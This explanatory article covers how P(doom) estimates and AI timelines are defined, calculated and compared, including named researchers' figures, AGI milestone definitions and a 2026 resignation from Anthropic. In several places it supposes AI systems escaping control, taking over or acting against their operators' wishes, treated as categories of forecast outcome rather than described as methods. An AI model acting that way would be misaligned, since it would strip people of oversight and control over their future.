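# P(doom) and AI timelines: how estimates of AI existential risk and arrival dates are made, and how far they can be trusted

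## What P(doom) and AI timelines are, and what a forecast must specify

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as AI systems taking permanent control of the world's future. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a single date or as probabilities over many dates. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

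Published values of P(doom) range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) list well-known people at both ends and note that there is no standard method for estimating it. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some arises because people are answering different questions that appear to be the same.

### Origin of the term

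The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated" and suspected that frightening people was good marketing. In that comment, "doom" meant the end of the world from any cause.

The term stayed rare for more than a decade. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a written discussion in late 2021, and it is unclear whether Shah got it from Tyler, heard it in private conversation or coined it independently. It spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about the technology. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it for general readers as the probability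 that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, destroys humanity. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. The same article noted that researchers and the public interpret these odds differently. Almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, but inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

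### Probability as a degree of belief

P(doom) is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency, because nobody can repeat the next century and count how often humanity dies out. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, compares it to watching a match between two teams that have never met and thinking that team A has a 20% chance of winning. Someone who believes this should be willing to stake four pounds to win one on a bet that A will not win, since the gains and losses would cancel out over many such bets. The comparison conveys what the number means, but betting can't discipline estimates of P(doom), because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. The explainer also concedes that a person's figure may change from day to day depending on what they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

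Evidence should change a degree of belief in a definite way. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with a die. The probability of a two is 1/6 (the prior), and it rises to 1/3 (the posterior) once someone reveals that the number is even. Everyone agrees on the prior for a die, but each forecaster of an unprecedented event has to choose one, and much of the final answer can come from that choice. For example, Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, although he knew of no mechanism by which it would. The figure mainly reflected the possibility that the models had missed such a mechanism.

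Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results, but P(doom) concerns a single event. If that event were extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Survival would tell us little, since someone who says 10% already thinks survival is 90% likely. Researchers can check someone's calibration on other questions, then argue about how far that skill carries over to P(doom).

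The median and mean of a group's forecasts can differ widely. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the last person's answer falls to 12%, the mean drops to 6% and the median does not change. Answers about AI risk tend to be lopsided, with many low values and a tail of very high ones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%. Neither figure is the "true" group view, because the median describes a typical respondent and the mean also reflects how high the highest answers are.

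### Five things a P(doom) must fix

A forecast must specify which outcome it covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Irreversible collapse means that civilisation has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future, even if some people remain alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course and has no realistic way to regain it, which could happen even while people are materially prosperous.

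Mass death is a separate outcome, because survivors might rebuild. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and allows eventual recovery. They include mass unemployment as an example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters, reserves "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 10% of the population.

These differences can reverse the apparent meaning of an estimate. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive could report a P(doom) near zero if "doom" means only extinction. In a comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), Vladimir Nesov imagined two people who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. One reports 90% and the other 5%, so they argue even though they agree. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, adds that disempowerment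 and extinction call for different priors, so a single starting probability for "doom" makes little sense.

Academic papers can also confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Ord as putting the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with some ten percentage points of that from AI. Ord's one in six is for existential catastrophes of every kind, including ones that people survive.

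**Deadline.** King found people using P(doom) for death within 5 to 10 years, for death within 80 to 200 years, and, in one podcaster's case, for AI killing everyone at any time in the indefinite future. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* uses "the coming decades". The probability of a given outcome can only stay the same or rise as the deadline moves later, so a figure without a deadline is almost impossible to interpret. Some forecasters set the deadline relative to an event instead, for example "within ten years of powerful AI". If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and extinction followed in 2054, the extinction would fall within that deadline but after a deadline of 2050.

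A P(doom) forecast must specify which causes of doom it counts. Many people picture an AI system that escapes control. Axios describes "doom" more broadly, as a catch-all that also includes people using AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in such cases the AI may work exactly as intended. A war that breaks out because AI has upset the balance of power is even harder to classify, since no AI system has done anything its owners did not want. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, with AI takeover accounting for 22 of those 46 points. Two forecasters with identical views can therefore report figures a factor of two apart if one counts only takeover and the other counts everything that goes wrong in a period of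 rapid change.

**Conditions.** "If we build AGI, there is a 20% chance of doom" is a conditional forecast because it gives the probability of one event assuming another happens. An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance that AGI is not built within the forecast period. People call both figures P(doom).

P(doom) also depends on policy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that the probability might be far lower under effective global regulation than under inaction, and that a bare number makes the risk look like a constant of nature. An unconditional forecast includes a guess about how people will respond, but forecasters usually leave that guess unstated. In an interview quoted by Axios, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he thought people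 would be likelier to rally against a higher risk. A low P(doom) based on that reasoning depends on people taking precautions, so it is not a reason to skip them. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* noted that the number can also be misread as the probability that doom is already unavoidable. Speakers usually mean the probability that it will happen.

A forecast must specify whether its figure comes from the forecaster's own reasoning or has been adjusted because informed people disagree. Hinton has given both kinds, above 50% for the first and 10 to 20% for the second. Both are legitimate, but mixing them distorts an average. Suppose Ana's own estimate is 10% and Ben's is 50%, but Ben hears Ana's figure and reports the midpoint, 30%. Their reports then average 20%, while their own estimates average 30%, because Ana's opinion is counted in both her report and Ben's.

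A forecaster who specified all five points might give an 8% chance that AI systems acting against their operators' wishes will leave no human alive at the end of 2100. That figure would allow for the possibility that nobody builds AGI and for the policies governments are likely to adopt. It would also reflect the forecaster's own reasoning, before any adjustment for other people's views. Hardly anyone states a forecast this fully, but readers can still ask which of these details a speaker would accept.

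### How a timeline enters P(doom)

A forecast of "AGI by 2035" must likewise specify which ability it means, how to recognise it, and the probability of reaching it by that date. "My median is 2035" means a 50% chance by then and a 50% chance of later or never. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is about the date. One forecaster with that median may be nearly sure that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, while another gives substantial probability to dates as early as 2028 and as late as 2070. A timeline may also assume that governments impose no pause and that investment continues.

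The two forecasts meet in a short piece of algebra. Let T be a deadline. Either AGI arrives by T or it does not, so the total risk has two parts:

P(doom by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(doom by T given AGI by T) + P(no AGI by T) × P(doom by T given no AGI by T)

If doom requires AGI, the second part is zero, and what remains is

P(doom by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(doom by T given AGI by T)

If there is a 50% chance of AGI by the deadline, and a 20% chance of doom by the deadline if AGI arrives, the chance of doom through AGI is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. This leaves out doom from weaker AI in cases where AGI doesn't arrive. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. If such systems carried even a 2% risk of doom in the half of cases without AGI, the total would be 11%.

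The same 10% can come from very different beliefs. A second forecaster might think AGI is certain by the deadline and 10% likely to end in doom, while a third might think AGI is only 10% likely by then but certain to end in doom. If AGI arrived tomorrow and nobody changed their mind about how dangerous it is, the first forecaster's P(doom) would double to 20%, the second's would stay at 10%, and the third's would rise to 100%. So a reader learns much more from the two factors than from their product. But separate figures are scarce. Growiec and Prettner divided P(doom) into four components and knew of no expert estimates for any of them.

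The two factors also depend on each other. If AGI comes sooner, harm has more time to occur before the deadline, and people have less time to prepare. Both effects raise the conditional risk. A shorter timeline therefore tends to raise P(doom by T) through both factors, unless early AGI would be easier to control.

### Converting one deadline into another

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, while Ord put the risk from AI at about 10% by 2100. These estimates cover different outcomes and have different deadlines, so a reader has to adjust for both before comparing them.

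The simplest method assumes a constant yearly risk, r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − r)¹⁰. If the ten-year risk is 10%, then (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes r about 1.05%. The chance of getting through the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 0.9^7.4, or about 46%, so the risk by 2100 is about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 decades would give 74%, which is too high because a catastrophe can only happen in a later decade if it has not happened in an earlier one. Under the same assumption, a 10% risk by 2100 is only about 1.4% per decade, so a person who says "10%" for the next decade is forecasting about seven times as much risk per decade as a person who says "10%" by 2100.

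The constant rate is itself a claim about AI, and a disputable one. Each row below starts from the same 10% over the first ten years:

| Assumption about the risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| All of it comes with the arrival of AGI, which is 50% likely in ten years, certain by 2100 and 20% likely to end in doom | 20% |
| There is an even chance that AI carries no such risk at all, and an even chance that it carries a steady 20% per decade | 40% |
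| The yearly rate is constant | 54% |
| The rate doubles every ten years | above 99% |

The first row suits people who think the danger is concentrated in the period when powerful AI appears. Humanity either keeps control then or loses it, and little risk remains afterwards. Ord's image of a precipice, a narrow ledge that humanity has to cross once, is close to this view. In the second row, the danger itself stays the same, but each decade without a catastrophe is some evidence that AI is the harmless kind, so people alive in 2060 would have reason to expect less risk per decade than people do now. The last row fits a world in which AI capabilities keep outpacing safeguards, though hardly anyone would expect that to continue for 74 years without a change of course.

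## The milestones that count as arrival: hit songs, Nobel-level discoveries and general cognitive parity

The question "When will AI arrive?" is too vague to answer, because people have called working software "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s. A forecaster has to name a milestone (an ability or event that would mark arrival) and give it resolution criteria (written rules for deciding whether it has happened).

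Marantz's *O.K., Doomer* (2024), a New Yorker article that appeared online as "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", explained timelines with the examples of "writing a Top Forty pop song", "making a Nobel-worthy scientific breakthrough" and achieving AGI, by which Marantz meant a machine equal to people at every kind of thinking. Marantz was describing dinner-party talk in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the article didn't need criteria for deciding when each milestone had been reached. But each phrase could refer to several events, some of which have already happened.

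### Hit songs

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when AI will be able to produce two kinds of song. The first is a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, delivered as a complete audio file. The second is a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the researchers' combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to produce the second kind by 2028.

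Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any would. AI could therefore meet the Top 40 milestone without anyone releasing a song.

The imitation and Top 40 items test different things. A convincing imitation of a minor Taylor Swift album track would satisfy the first but might never chart, while a hit in a new style would satisfy the second without sounding like any existing artist. Researchers could test imitation by playing people real and artificial songs and counting how often they guess correctly. "Good enough to reach the Top 40" is harder to test, because an unreleased song has no chart position. An actual chart entry is useful evidence, but charts are based on sales, streams or radio plays, which depend on fame and promotion as well as on the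 music.

The choice of chart also matters. "US Top 40" usually means the first forty places of the *Billboard* Hot 100, the main American singles chart, though "Top 40" is also the name of a radio format. In 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated country song by a virtual artist called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart. According to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026), about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart, so the song's position was weak evidence of wide popularity.

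"Rubberz", a synthpop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, came much closer. It had risen to number 58 on the Hot 100 by 4 August 2026, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026), which called it the chart's first AI-generated hit. Fenix Flexin and the song's producer denied using AI. Another producer, Medasin, then showed how easily the music generator Treblo could reproduce the vocal style and some of the lyrical motifs. Treblo's own detection tool, which the company says has a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, rated the song "very likely Treblo". A few days later Fenix Flexin admitted using AI, as Catlin reported in *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (2026).

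Number 58 is 18 places short of the Top 40, but it is still strong evidence about quality, since any musician could use the tool and the survey item allows a leading laboratory a year of work. However, Fenix Flexin already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and the months of argument over the song gave it publicity. "Rubberz" also does not satisfy the imitation item, because some listeners suspected AI from the advance snippets.

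A version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums, made by the producer Josh Fawaz, peaked at number two on a national top 20 chart in Australia in May 2026. In late August it was in fourth place after 16 weeks in the top 20. Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the chart the "top 20 Australian singles chart" of the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA). That name may refer to ARIA's ranking of Australian acts, in which case the track was not competing with foreign hits. Fawaz's version meets a milestone of "an AI voice on a hit record", but not Marantz's milestone of *writing* a pop song, because people wrote "Like a Prayer" in the 1980s.

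The Australian charts also show how much a result can depend on what a chart counts. In July, Varvaris reported in *Global AI Music Standards Agreed As Alleged AI Song Dominates Aus Radio* (2026) that an alleged AI song had topped the country's radio charts while it was still slowly climbing ARIA's Dance Singles Chart. Listeners may not have known they were hearing AI, because Fawaz's track gained credits for its AI vocals and drums only after a backlash (Jenke, *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash*, 2026).

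New rules have since made chart positions a worse test of what AI can do. In July 2026 the three largest record companies proposed that a track should qualify for charts only if a human primarily created it, any AI tool behind it was licensed, and nobody had manipulated its streaming numbers. In August ARIA went further, barring wholly AI-generated tracks and requiring that "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments". A forecast that an AI song would reach ARIA's top ten in 2027 could now be wrong however good the music is.

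The rules may also miss some AI songs. Hypebot's opinion piece *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) argues that the new labelling and chart rules identify AI recordings but ignore AI-assisted writing, and that nobody could enforce a rule against such writing. ARIA's requirement does mention writing, but people could record a song that AI wrote and leave little trace of its origin. Such a song would be closer to Marantz's milestone than anything Fawaz did, and it might pass as an ordinary hit.

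### Nobel-level discoveries

"A Nobel-worthy breakthrough" can mean a result as important as those that win prizes, or one for which a committee has awarded the prize. People also use "Nobel-level" for a system that works as well as a laureate across many fields. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of all three meanings because few problems in mathematics are as famous.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero). Some of these zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all of those lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*,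 November 2026).

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, then ran computer checks of the proof and its extension to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed both results and a 76,000-line version of the proof posted on 25 November.

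Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, a mathematician, describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean checks don't show more precisely how to divide the credit, because they establish only that each step follows from earlier ones, whether a person or a machine thought of it.

As a result of prize quality, the proof clearly qualifies, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers one million dollars. The respondents to the 2023 survey had expected AI to need 27 years to solve problems of that kind. Whether the proof counts as a discovery *by AI* depends on how much help the criteria allow:

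- If AI must have made an essential contribution, the proof qualifies.
- If AI must have done most of the work, it probably qualifies, but someone would have to decide how to weigh the choice of approach against the carrying out of it.
- If AI must have worked from the problem statement alone, the proof does not qualify, because by Alpöge's own account a person guided the approach.

Forecasters seldom say which of these milestones they mean. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did when they drew up ten tasks for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. One task is to make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement, which is close to the strictest of these milestones.

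A prize is easier to verify than a "prize-worthy" result, but it comes late and depends on rules that have little to do with AI. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians, so a correct proof can take years to win the prize. Nobel committees often wait much longer, and they give the science prizes only to people. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A forecast that "AI will win a Nobel Prize by 2030" therefore came true in 2024 if a prize for work done with AI is enough, but is impossible if the AI itself has to be the laureate.

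Laureate-level ability across fields is a much higher bar. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, defining powerful AI partly as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". One proof is little evidence of such ability, however famous the problem. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI because a computer can check a finished proof. A biologist with a promising drug idea has to wait for experiments, and an economist may never get a clean test.

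More results would strengthen the case only if the same system produced them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions. OpenAI says an internal model found the proof and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) uses this case to warn against crediting one system with the work of several. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can do mathematics of the highest importance, but not that the same model could solve the Navier–Stokes problem, let alone do a laureate's work in chemistry or medicine.

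### General cognitive parity

AGI has more definitions than either of the other milestones. Five of them matter for the forecasts in later sections.

Grace and colleagues use two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without any help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than "human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both concern feasibility rather than adoption, so HLMI could arrive before anyone lost a job to it. The machines must also be cheaper than human workers, so a robot surgeon that outperformed every human surgeon but cost twice as much would not be enough.

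Two more milestones come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its questions about the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system use a list of tests instead of a broad definition, and a single system must pass them all. The system cannot be a bundle of specialised programs, and must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question.

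For the weakly general question, the tests are:

- a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which, at the standard of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- a score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages;
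- exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The tests for the general question are harder. The machine must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it. Given a suitable robot body, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on a set of job-interview-level programming problems.

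The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | Scope | Human standard | Physical work | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Included | Judgement |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers, on quality and cost | Included | Judgement |
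| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Varies; for example, the 75th percentile of students | None | Test results |
| Metaculus, general | Four tests | Varies; for example, 90% on exam questions | Building a model car | Test results |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Not required | Judgement |

The 2023 respondents put FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, even though the two look almost identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their suggestions is that people pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks.

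The five have no single order of difficulty. A system with no robot body could be a TED-AI but fail to reach HLMI because it could not wire a house. Conversely, if "human workers" in the HLMI definition means typical workers rather than the best ones, machines could reach HLMI while top experts were still ahead of them in some fields.

Suppose a forecaster expects software to match top experts at all mental work in 2030, robots to match tradespeople in 2040, and those robots to become cheaper than tradespeople in 2045. They should answer "2030" to a question about TED-AI and "2045" to one about HLMI. A newspaper that reported both as dates for "AGI" would wrongly suggest a 15-year disagreement.

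The Metaculus questions are the easiest of the five to settle, but a precise test can be a poor measure of general intelligence. The weakly general question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Developers train large models on much of the internet, so they may be unable to show that a model meets this condition, even if it answers every question correctly. A system could surpass every living scientist and still fail the general question because it lacked a robot hand that could build a toy Ferrari. HLMI and TED-AI are closer to what people care about, but reasonable judges could disagree for years about whether either had arrived.

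These differences affect P(doom) because a forecaster can multiply the chance of AGI by the chance of doom given AGI only if both use the same definition. Suppose that by 2040 weakly general AI is 95% likely and TED-AI is 50% likely, and that the chance of doom by then is 20% if TED-AI arrives. The risk through TED-AI is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Someone who took the 95% from one source and the 20% from another would overstate it at 19%, because the 20% applies to TED-AI. Weakly general AI, which can pass a school exam and play an old video game, may not be able to overpower anyone.

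### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors behind the model and another 400,000 to come. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He was more direct in an interview quoted by AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

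AGI Society notes that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. In the same interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for avoiding the undefined word "intelligent" and proposing a test instead. The interviewer remarked that the meaning of AGI still sounded unsettled, and Brockman agreed.

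Their companies do have definitions, but these differ. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fox Business describes Nvidia's as a system that earns top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields. A model could therefore meet Nvidia's definition through exam results alone, without meeting OpenAI's.

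Astra's results support some definitions much better than others. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which fits an exam-based definition well. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 59.3% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These last three scores do not rule out AGI in OpenAI's sense, since people fail at such tasks too, but they fall well short of demonstrating it. They are even further from demonstrating TED-AI, which requires top-expert performance at nearly everything. HLMI and FAOL also cover manual work, and Astra's published results on reasoning, software, science and office tasks give no reason to think it can do that.

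People can agree on a test and still disagree about how to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. A forecast that "AI will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which set-up the forecaster had in mind. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also cautions that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

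Without a definition, the same person can announce arrival more than once. This was Huang's second declaration of the year, according to TechSpot (2026). He based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which carry out tasks for their users. Nobody could show either declaration was false, because Huang had not said what would count against it. He also had a commercial interest in the claim, and TechSpot thought both announcements sounded like attempts to sell chips. Investors took little notice, judging by the headline of Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that, on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

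Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Under the bet's terms, success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but also criticised Marcus. He had earlier helped to write a definition of AGI, but the post argued that several of the ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

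That criticism has some force, since most people could not write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, yet we still consider them generally intelligent. But Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, about 20 months before OpenAI released Astra. Even if the milestones are too demanding, critics can still check at the end of 2027 whether AI has met them.

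## Figures given by named individuals, and whether such numbers mean anything

Most P(doom) figures began as single remarks in interviews, podcasts and social media posts, which journalists later collected into lists. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. At the low end, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In 2024 he had put it below 0.01%.

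Someone who puts P(doom) at 99.99% gives odds of about 10,000 to 1 that doom will happen, and someone who puts it at 0.01% gives about the same odds that it won't. To move the second person to the first person's estimate, evidence would have to be about 100 million times more likely if doom is coming than if it is not. No single finding is likely to be that strong, so the two must differ in their priors, in how they read a large body of evidence, or in what they mean by "doom".

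| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Date | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 95% | "Doom" | None | Undated | Argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | "Doom", if someone builds superintelligence | None | October 2026 | Personal uncertainty |
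| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI | April 2023 | Judgement, with separate figures for parts of the total |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | September 2025 | None reported |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | July 2023 | Chances of human-level AI and of its being turned against humanity |
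| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | None | August 2026 | "Gut feeling" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | Personal view |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None | September 2026 | None reported |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None | April 2024 | Less likely than a fatal asteroid |
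| Grady Booch, software engineer | About 0% | "Doom" | None | December 2023 | As likely as all the oxygen in a room moving to one corner |

Only Christiano and Hubinger gave both a definite outcome and a deadline. Nanda's figure is similar to Hubinger's, but it has no deadline, so it could mean much less risk per decade. These ten people are also a poor sample of expert opinion, because lists of such figures favour famous people and striking numbers. Eight of the ten gave figures well above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

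Bengio's 20% is the only figure here with reported arithmetic behind it. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product is more than 25%, so his 20% must include some further allowance or rounding. The inputs date from July 2023. If he now thought human-level AI was 90% likely within the decade and changed nothing else, the product would rise to more than 45%.

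Hinton, who has given a number himself, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Nanda used to refuse to give a figure. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reports that he told an interviewer he wasn't confident in his answer, and that the habit of demanding quick figures makes them look more important than they are. By late September 2026 he was willing to give a lower limit in a video. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that he called a risk of at least 10% "ridiculously high". A lower limit is easier to defend than a point estimate because he only has to rule out smaller values.

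### Arrival dates

Individuals' timelines are as hard to compare as their P(doom)s. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

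Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). His date is ten years later than Patel's partly because full automation also covers manual work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. So he takes Patel's scenario seriously but thinks it is unlikely that soon. Patel's "expects" could mean he is 55% or 95% confident, so it is hard to say how far apart they are.

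*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That phrase describes the earliest part of someone's range. Erdil could accept a small chance of superintelligence in 2027 and keep his median at 2040, so a reader who mistakes "as soon as" for a central forecast could be wrong by more than a decade.

### The September 2026 episode

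Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

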